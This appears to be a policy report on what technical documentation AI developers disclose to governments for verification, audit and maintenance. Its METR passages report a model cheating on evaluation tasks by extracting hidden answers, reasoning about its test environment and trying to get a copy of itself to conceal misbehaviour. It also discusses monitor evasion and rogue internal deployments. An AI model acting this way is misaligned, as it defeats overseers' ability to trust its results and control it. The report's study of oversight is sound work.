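# Disclosure of Technical Documentation by AI Developers to Governments

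## What technical documentation is and why governments want it

An AI model's technical documentation is the set of records that describe how its developer designed, trained, tested, secured and deployed it. It can range from a few published pages on the model's strengths and weaknesses to the training code and data. Governments want it mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Laws often identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

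Governments regulate, test and buy AI models, and in each role they depend on what the developer tells them. An outsider can question a model, but its answers do not reveal what data it was trained on, which tests it failed before release, or who inside the company could copy its weights (the numbers set by training that, together with the code that runs them, make up the working model). *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes an information deficit between industry and government, and cites early drafts of the AI Act, which left out general-purpose models, as an example. It points out that aviation regulators can inspect new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new products. AI regulators have had much less information to work with.

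Developers first wrote such documents voluntarily. In 2019 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short sheet that gives a model's intended uses, its limits and its measured performance for different groups of people. Companies later began to sell general-purpose models with filters and monitoring, and some published longer system cards covering the whole product's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023. That year several leading developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and an executive order then made some reporting compulsory for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply that August, and California passed a transparency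 law the same year. Even so, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

### How developers build a model, and what records they leave

A developer first gathers training data. It collects text, code and images from the public web, licenses some material, takes some from its own users, pays people to write some and generates more with other models. Staff then filter the collection, for example to remove duplicates. Engineers choose an architecture, which is the layout of the neural network. In the main training run, thousands of specialised chips pass the data through the network for weeks or months. The network predicts the next fragment of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make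 later predictions more accurate.

After its main training run, a model continues text fluently but does not yet follow instructions reliably. Further training, called post-training, makes it do so. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the main run, including ways of using more computing power on each answer. Documentation that covered only the main run would therefore omit much of what makes a current model capable.

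The developer builds safeguards around the trained model, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and protects the weights against theft. It then deploys the model by selling access over the internet or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After deployment, it usually changes both the model and the software around it.

Most of the records listed below come from what Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report and from the scoring criteria in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual measure of how much developers publish. Developers produce the logs, trial results, saved versions and version histories as a normal part of engineering.

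| Stage | Typical records |
|---|---|
| Data | Sources; licences and payments; instructions to paid writers; filtering methods; size and make-up by language and subject |
| Architecture | Design specification; model code; results of smaller trial runs |
| Training | Training objective; code and settings; hardware, compute and energy used; logs; saved intermediate versions of the weights |
| Post-training | Human ratings; the reward model or other scoring rule; training code and settings |
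| Safeguards | Safety test results, with the code and data behind them; descriptions of filters and monitoring; security standards; rules for screening staff and customers |
| Deployment | Usage statistics; incident and near-miss reports; version history; maintenance plan |

Logs and version histories accumulate without anyone requesting them, but a risk assessment exists only if someone writes it. A government that wants one at a particular stage therefore has to ask for it before that stage ends.

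### Verification, audit and maintenance

Officials ask for these records for different purposes, and the purpose decides which ones are any use.

Verification means checking a developer's claim against evidence other than the developer's word. Suppose a company announces that its model answers 90% of the questions in a medical exam correctly. If the exam was in the training data, the model may have memorised it. To check the claim, an official needs the questions, the exact version of the model, the scoring method and the results of a search for the questions in the training data. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened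 or withheld bad results.

An audit is a structured review of whether a developer and its models meet a stated standard. Aviation has long used audits. The DO-178C standard for aircraft software, which Kierans and colleagues take as a model for AI, requires manufacturers to keep traceable documents throughout the software's life, so that an inspector can follow a requirement through to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. US and European aviation authorities rely on those documents in their audits. An auditor at an AI company might compare the written safety policy with the dates of the tests, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release and the release itself. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole organisation, including models that a company uses only internally, because harm can arise without any public release. Their definition of an audit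 also includes verifying claims, and one team may well do both jobs. The two jobs still need different documents, because the records of a single experiment may settle a claim, while a standard usually concerns how a company behaves over months.

Maintenance means keeping a system working, secure and fit for its purpose after delivery. If a health ministry runs a model on its own servers and the supplier goes out of business, the ministry needs the weights, the code that runs them, the settings, a list of the software and hardware they depend on, and tests to confirm that the model behaves the same after a move to new chips. Proposals for safety reporting are of little help here. Kolt and colleagues include a "model maintenance plan" in a model card, but a plan describes what the developer intends to do, which is of limited use once the developer has gone. Defence ministries are familiar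 with this problem from equipment they bought without the data to repair it.

A government that asks for the wrong set of documents may receive a lot of material without solving its problem. Complete test records would let officials confirm a safety claim, but would not let the health ministry restart its model. The ministry could keep its service going with the weights and running code, but could not tell from them whether the developer had followed its own safety policy. Some material serves both purposes, such as the code and data behind a safety test, which officials can use to repeat the test and technicians can use to run it again after an update.

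### Documents about a model and access to the model

Technical documentation describes a model, while access lets officials use the model themselves, by sending it questions or, at the deepest level, by examining its weights. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists the power to request information separately from the power to request access to a model for evaluation. Both powers have been in force since 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, officials request documents first and may then evaluate the model if the information they receive is insufficient.

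Documentation and direct tests cannot replace each other. Tests can show that a document is too favorable or out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. But a test covers only the situations that the testers thought of, and tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. This makes the company's internal records more valuable, since they contain information that questioning from outside cannot reliably recover, such as what the developer rewarded during post-training.

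### Public and confidential disclosure

A developer may publish a document for everyone or give it to officials in confidence. Publication lets rival companies, journalists and academics look for mistakes, but companies publish less than they used to. Wan and colleagues gave companies an average transparency score of 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect the 2025 edition's new criteria and added companies, but some of it comes from companies withholding information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and both matter to officials who want to know how a model was made.

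The index measures only what companies make public, and a government might hold far more. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share details of development and deployment only with government, because those details are commercially sensitive. Information on risks and safeguards would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contribute information of their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. They offer no precise rule for sorting such cases.

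Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone cannot establish trust, since many of the details are legitimately confidential and only an expert can interpret them. They would have auditors read the confidential material and publish a summary or redacted report, with the full version going to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator. This seems right for model weights and security measures, whose publication could help a thief. But the public then has to trust whoever reads the material, which is hard to sustain when officials publish nothing. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, reported in November 2026 that the US government's testing body had stopped releasing its reports on how safely certain systems performed, and that Congress had started to ask why.

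### The document, the right to use it and the ability to understand it

A government that has a document also needs the right to use and share it. Nondisclosure terms may restrict a file to named people in one room, and trade secret law may limit what officials can pass on. These restrictions can also prevent agencies from sharing documents with each other. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best readers of reports in their own fields, but an agency that has promised to keep a report to itself cannot send it to them.

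The third condition is that governments can understand what they receive, which takes staff, computers and software. Kolt and colleagues say any government body that receives reports should have technical competence, secure storage, independence, and the authority to act on what it learns. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. The three public bodies that matter most here have developed these capacities unevenly.

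The US body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the new name uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. According to NIST's page on the centre, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and carries out unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader. Even so, NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on the centre's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task.

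The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release and does its own research. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the companies it collaborates with give it privileged access to their development methods. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced that it would take over the institute from the science and technology department, which the government was breaking up (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

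The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal authority. It can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines. In late August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, including to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The office needs enough staff to review the replies. The Commission's *European AI Office* page lists more than 125 staff, but they are spread across six units that cover robotics and health as well as safety and compliance. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

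## What an evaluator needs to verify a developer's claims

An agency with few technical staff cannot read everything a developer holds, so it has to know which records it needs to check each claim. Much of the practical evidence on this comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers for years.

### The documents and the claims they support

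An evaluator first needs to know which model produced a test result, because a reassuring result may come from a model other than the one on sale. A large developer keeps many models at once, including intermediate versions, previews for partners, variants tuned for one customer, and research models that it never sells. Brundage and colleagues point out that even an unchanged model behaves differently when the developer alters its filters, its tools or its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation). A record of the model version, filters, tools and system prompt supports the claim that the tested model is the one on sale, and it lets an evaluator repeat a test on the same configuration. The evaluator needs further evidence to prove that the record matches the running model.

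Records of architecture and compute help an evaluator check claims about a model's size, such as a claim that it falls below a legal threshold. For a network that uses all its weights on every fragment of text, engineers estimate training compute at about six operations per weight per fragment. A model with 400 billion weights trained on 15 trillion fragments would have taken about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. An evaluator can compare that figure with the hours logged on the chips. Compute records also help to explain progress, because benchmark scores alone can't show whether faster growth in training compute caused it. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using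 AI to speed up its own development?*.

Developers often claim that they filtered dangerous or private material out of the training data. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI lists public web pages, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers as data sources, and describes its filtering as "rigorous". The card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, opens its data section with almost the same sentence. Readers cannot check either description. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of more useful disclosure. At the least, a developer would name the topics and websites it excluded. A fuller account would estimate how much dual-use material, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, got past the filters. The fullest would give the exact make-up of the data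 and let evaluators search it under controlled conditions. Evaluators could then look for test questions or for instructions on handling dangerous viruses. Without that access, they will struggle to tell whether a model never learnt a subject or learnt it and does not show it.

Post-training records show what the developer rewarded. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) took some reassurance from OpenAI's practice of not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may stop writing it down. An evaluator then cannot tell from a clean transcript whether the model had no bad intentions or had learnt to leave them out. The scoring rules and training logs can show whether the developer penalised such reasoning.

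The same evaluation shows why evaluators need the test set-up and raw results as well as the score. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. An official who received only one of them would not know how much it depended on a scoring decision. Access to the transcripts would allow someone to score the attempts again.

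The usual claim about safeguards is that filters and refusal training stop people from getting dangerous help. To check this, an evaluator needs a list of the filters, the thresholds at which they act, their measured error rates, and permission to switch them off. Comparing the model's answers with and without a filter shows whether the model lacks the knowledge or the filter is blocking it. Without that comparison, an evaluator cannot estimate how much harm would follow if an attacker bypassed the filter.

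Security claims are mostly about who could steal or alter the weights. An evaluator can use access lists, server logs, reports of attempted break-ins and the results of commissioned attacks to check whether the people who copied a file had permission to do so. Questioning the model reveals almost nothing about this. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems exposed, and a thief who takes the weights can run them without the company's filters.

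A developer may claim that it tested a model before its own staff relied on it. Dated records of internal use, including the tasks and permissions that staff gave the model, allow an evaluator to compare the first day of use with the dates of the tests. If the developer withholds these records, outsiders can judge only the risks that begin at public release.

### Repeating a test that the model failed

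Take a developer that reports that its model failed to write a working attack on a certain piece of software. To repeat the test, an evaluator needs:

- the exact model version and its settings;
- the full prompts, including the system prompt and any hints;
- the tools the model could use, such as web search or a computer to run code on, and the software that let it work through many steps;
- the compute budget, in time or text, for each attempt;
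- the number of attempts and the outcome of each one;
- the state of the safeguards, including whether testers used a version trained to refuse;
- the rule for deciding what counted as success.

Most of these appear in the reporting checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities, though much of it would also suit tests of cyberattack capabilities. One gap they cite in published reports concerns OpenAI, which turned a published multiple-choice test into one with open-ended questions. The change may well have improved the test, but readers can interpret the score only if they know exactly what changed. If details would help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to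 an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

The number of attempts is easy to leave out, and it can reverse the conclusion. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Let p be 2%:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
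| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 87% |

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of attempts, a developer that tries once will almost certainly see it fail, and one that tries ten times will see only failures 82% of the time. An attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^100). An evaluator therefore cannot verify a report that omits the number of attempts, since a developer could truthfully write "the model failed" about models that pose very different risks. Even a hundred failures in a row leave some doubt, because a model with a 2% success rate would produce them 13% of the time. It takes 149 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

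The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which may not be true in practice. An average of 2% over fifty tasks could mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other forty-nine, in which case repeated attempts would not help. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each task as well as the average. Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise a success. This is easy with code, which either runs or does not, but much harder with instructions for making a pathogen.

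### Why questions to the model are not enough

In 2024, most outside auditors of leading models had only black-box access, which let them send questions and read the answers but not look inside the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that this left serious gaps. Testers cannot try every input, so they can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

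Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which lets them inspect a model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. Further training matters because a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training and bring back abilities that seemed to have gone. Inspecting the calculations could help an auditor find out, for example, whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who can only question the model can show only that it didn't do so in the cases tested. One with white-box access could also check whether the internal calculations contain any trace of the user's politics. Finding none would be stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to base the flattery on, although Casper and colleagues accept that the methods for reading a network's internals are imperfect.

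They also recommended what they called outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Their case is partly practical, since finding settings that work for further training can take weeks or months and the developer already has them. Auditors who know what the company has tested can also concentrate on untested areas.

Two years later Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside evaluators still often had little time and only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. Two evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations. It also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term,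 so Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels. The lowest lets evaluators question the model and gives them minimal information about it, which might suit a minor update. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internals and more substantial documents, for releases that are markedly more capable. The highest gives full access and comprehensive documents, for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. They believe these levels correspond to the Code's wording, but this is their interpretation, not the Commission's. They also acknowledge that greater access carries a risk, since even the probabilities that a model assigns to each next word can help an outsider work out its size and design.

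Some developers began to hand over more documents. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR redacted the checklist's wording, as Lucas Sato of METR confirmed, so the public cannot judge how useful the answers were. By March 2026, METR (2026) was reviewing an unredacted report from Anthropic on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, along with other internal material, so it could judge what the public version left out.

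Some people would reply that an evaluator learns more from running a model than from any document. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because a system's outputs are concrete evidence about that particular system and show how it would behave in practice.

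An evaluator can check many claims about what a model can do by running it. If the model produces a working attack, the claim that it cannot is false, whatever the documents contain. But a failure proves much less than a success, as the repeated-attempts calculation shows, and test behaviour is a weaker guide when the model can recognise a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR concluded that a traditional test before release cannot establish whether future models have merely become better at evading monitoring. Establishing that would take deep access to the company's internal systems. Questioning the model also cannot reveal how many chips the company used. An official with time for only one kind of evidence should run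 the model to check a claim about its abilities, and read the records to check a claim about training, security or internal use.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor takes on trust. The costs given by Brundage and colleagues are their own rough estimates.

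| Level | Time and cost | Access, added at each level | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Questions to several versions, with filters on and off; selected documents; written statements by the company | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled prompting; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
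| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; compute records; decision records; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas not sampled; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion; tampering with the monitoring or the hardware supply |
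| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; surprise inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

The largest practical difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts what the company states. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under examination is the one in use. The auditor also verifies most or all of the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. An auditor cannot reliably detect deliberate deception by the company at either level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

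The higher levels also guard against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company but wrong about the whole. An auditor might examine the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one. A model that is safe in conversation may become dangerous once other software lets it take actions. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

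"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, projected that audits at AI Assurance Level 2 (AAL-2) would become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, all if there was new investment. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of an AAL-2 audit, since it took about 11 weeks and drew on internal data and staff interviews. But it examined how fast the company's models were improving, and an AAL-2 audit would also have to cover safeguards, security and decision-making.

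### Models in use inside the company

Developers now use their strongest models to write code, generate training data and help with research, sometimes long before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model used for such work, including models that customers can also use. It sorts the information developers should disclose into four categories.

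The first is information about capabilities, which covers how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of software and research work, and what share of the company's computing power for running models goes to internal ones. Disclosing this would let outsiders see a jump in ability before release. It could also reveal a new training run to competitors, or push them to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and publishing later, with summary figures in place of exact amounts of compute.

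Usage covers the tasks models do, how long they work without human direction, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. These facts help an evaluator judge how far an error could spread, but disclosing them may expose the company's working methods and attract criticism.

Documentation of safety mitigations covers monitoring, human approval and the results of attempts to defeat both. Outside scrutiny can improve these mitigations. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. But a detailed description of a monitor could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues see less danger in describing how a company trains a model to behave well, and would send details of specific safeguards only to trusted third parties.

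Governance records cover prohibited uses, the number and seniority of staff with access, and plans for responding to worrying behaviour. They help outsiders judge whether a few insiders could misuse a powerful model. But they can also embarrass a company, and a company that expects to publish its findings may search less thoroughly for problems. Companies may also point to a competitor's weaker rules to excuse their own.

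Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who will not disclose everything prioritise four items: which behaviours they monitor and how they would respond, how the abilities of their internal models differ from those of their public models, which safeguards apply, and how much human review the training process gets. They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

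They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic, because a record deters lying only if someone eventually learns the truth, and it does nothing about honest reports that rest on weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and found that that part did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents and questions that were not detailed enough. The report also drew heavily on unpublished material, some of which METR had seen through other work with the company.

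An evaluator can check more when companies share their models as well as their reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared confidential information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact their own confidential information or withdraw without a public announcement. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

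Redaction limited the November assessment of Anthropic more severely. It restricted what METR could publish about its detailed estimates, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A government that wants to check the estimate itself would need the data METR saw.

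## What a government needs to maintain a model without its developer

An agency that uses a model to process benefit claims or summarise medical notes has to keep it working for years, perhaps after the developer has closed or fallen out with the government, whereas an evaluator can finish its work in a few weeks. How much documentation the agency needs depends on how much of the developer's work it has to take over.

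### Six maintenance tasks

The tasks below run roughly from easiest to hardest. Each one also needs most of the material in the rows above it.

| Task | What it adds to the list | What goes wrong if an item is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | Weights; tokenizer; inference code (the software that runs the model); conversation format; numerical settings | The model does not start, produces nonsense, or works slightly worse than it should |
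| Monitor it | Evaluation suite with the developer's own results; usage logs | Staff cannot tell a fault from the model's usual error rate |
| Repair its safeguards | The filters, their thresholds and training examples; post-training data on refusals | Staff have to build a new filter and cannot compare it with the old one |
| Fine-tune it | Training code and settings; the rest of the post-training data; ideally, weights saved before post-training | The model gains one skill and loses others, possibly including its refusals |
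| Move it to new hardware | Source code for chip-specific routines; list of software dependencies; sample outputs to compare against | The model fails to start, or starts and gives different answers |
| Retrain it | The full training data and its order; filtering code; training logs; a very large number of chips | Staff can build a similar model at best |

A model works on numbers, so a tokenizer splits text into fragments and gives each fragment a number. The weights work only with the numbering that the developer used in training. With a different tokenizer, the model produces gibberish, which staff would notice at once. Wrong numerical settings do damage that is harder to notice. On its page for the downloadable model Qwen3.8, Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, recommends values for the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each fragment) and five other settings.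 It also warns that support for these settings varies between software packages.

Size is also a problem. Qwen3.8 has 2.4 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 4.8 terabytes, too much to fit in the memory of 32 Nvidia H200 chips (four servers with eight chips each). Storing each weight in one byte would halve that, but the rounding can change the model's answers, so the documents need to state which format the developer tested.

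Monitoring mostly means asking the model the same questions at regular intervals and comparing the results, so a government needs the old results as much as the questions. If a health ministry first runs a medical test after its supplier has gone and the model scores 91%, the ministry cannot tell whether the model used to score 95%.

Many safeguards are separate, smaller models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs, and a ministry may have to retrain one when attackers find a way round it. Retraining may fail even if the ministry follows the developer's instructions exactly. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, trained a small model 59 times to detect made-up answers, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. Most runs reached an accuracy of about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required level, and several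 did little better than guessing. Such failures can be hard to notice, because a failed detector may flag nothing, just as a working one would if the main model made no mistakes.

A ministry that needs only one working filter can train several and keep the best, provided it has examples that the filter should catch. If it wants to retrain automatically every month without checking each result, it needs far more evidence that the training procedure is reliable. It takes 59 training runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a procedure fails less than one time in twenty. Developers could easily report a failure rate, since they see the failed runs, but Choi and colleagues looked at 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found no model card that gave one.

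Fine-tuning a model for one task changes weights that its other abilities depend on. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon put one model through eight stages of post-training. The stage that rewarded correct reasoning raised the model's score on a set of hard science questions from 68.2 to 73.5, but its score on a mathematics contest fell from 90.8 to 88.0. An agency that fine-tunes a model on tax law could similarly weaken its other abilities or its refusals. Mixing some of the original post-training data into the new training helps to prevent this, but the agency cannot do so if the developer has not shared that data.

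Moving a model to new hardware can be trivial or very hard, depending on whether anyone has adapted the software to the new chips. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 100 machine-learning papers on a cluster with Arm-based processors. One agent failed to install the software for eight papers whose authors had released everything, and in five of those cases a package had no ready-made version for that type of processor. A stronger agent had the same problem and, for one paper, rebuilt the package from its source code. For another paper, it substituted a version it had not validated, and the grader rejected the result. A ministry would need the source code to rebuild a package, and sample outputs from the old machine to validate a substitute.

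Common file formats reduce this work. *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement* (Bright, Emeny and colleagues, 2026) recommends one called ONNX and claims that it lets a model run on another supplier's software with no loss of performance. That seems too confident as a general rule, because the paper also warns that a model can be hard to convert if its performance depends on one vendor's optimisations, and frontier models are heavily optimised.

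Retraining is the last resort. A government might want to retrain a model if the training data contained a hidden trigger, or if a court ordered the removal of someone's records. In most other cases, buying a different model would be cheaper.

### What would count as a complete technical data package

Defence buyers have long had to specify how much documentation they want. They call the drawings, specifications and other data that define an item a technical data package. In *MIL STD 31000 TDPs in Acquisition*, a set of slides on an earlier edition of the US standard for these packages, Windham (2024) calls the package "the single authoritative definition of the product". *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reproduces the three levels of technical data package in the current edition, MIL-STD-31000C.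 The Pentagon wrote these levels for manufactured items, so the AI columns here are an analogy.

| Level | What the package contains or allows | Nearest AI documents | Tasks they support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Simple sketches and basic text, possibly a performance specification | Model card or system card; outline of the architecture | None, though they help a buyer choose |
| Developmental | Analysis of a specific design, prototypes, and limited production by the original designer or with its help | Weights; inference code; a report that describes training in general terms | Running, monitoring and some fine-tuning |
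| Product | Manufacture by a competent manufacturer, with no extra design work and no recourse to the original designer | All the data, code, settings, logs and tests | All six |

The analogy breaks down at one point. A factory needs drawings because nobody can copy a gearbox by pressing a button. Anyone can copy a file of weights perfectly, and the copy will do whatever the original does. Taken literally, then, weights and running code already pass the product-level test, since they let another company duplicate the item without the designer's help. But a maintainer also has to change things. Engineers with a full set of drawings can alter one part and know what the rest does. Engineers with only the weights have the finished article and no drawings. A product-level package for a model should therefore allow a competent team to rebuild it as well as copy it, and would have to include:

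- the weights, tokenizer, inference code and settings of the exact version delivered;
- the training data, or a lawful way to get it, with a record of the order in which the model received it;
- the code that filtered the data and ran each stage of training;
- the human ratings and scoring models from post-training;
- logs and intermediate versions, so that a team can tell early on whether a rebuild is going wrong;
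- a list of the software and hardware, with version numbers;
- tests with pass marks, and the share of reruns that fail them.

The last item specifies how much difference between training runs is acceptable, like the tolerances on an engineering drawing. A buyer needs to know this because two runs rarely produce identical weights.

Few developers release anything close to this, and those that do build much smaller models. A government could reasonably ask for less, depending on the work it plans to do. GAO describes two levels of maintenance: field-level work, such as inspection and servicing, and depot-level work, such as overhauls, rebuilding and software maintenance. It warns that military maintainers may be unable to do depot-level work if the package a programme bought does not cover that work. An AI buyer would also benefit from matching its purchase to its maintenance plans. An agency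 that plans only to run and monitor a model has no use for the training data, but one that expects to change the model for ten years should get a price for the training material before it signs the contract.

Bright and colleagues propose an intermediate list for military AI. The developer would provide architecture descriptions, an inventory of software components, interface specifications, test procedures, operating manuals, and source code for anything the government paid to develop. It would also provide the weights and training parameters if the model was trained on the government's own data. Developers train frontier models mostly at their own expense and on their own data, so this proposal would often not give the government their source code, weights or training parameters.

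### Models on the developer's cloud and on government computers

Everything so far assumes that the government has the weights, but often it doesn't. If the developer runs the model on its own cloud, the agency sends questions over a network and receives answers. The agency can monitor the model from outside, and the developer does everything else. The agency benefits because it needs no chips of its own and the developer can fix a newly discovered weakness for every customer at once. If an agency instead installs the model on its own computers, the model stays the same until the agency's staff change it, and the agency becomes responsible for repairs.

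Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft offer other developers' models through their own services. An agency that uses a model this way may have no copy of the weights that it could take elsewhere, even if the servers are in a secure government facility. Bright and colleagues call this kind of dependence platform lock-in.

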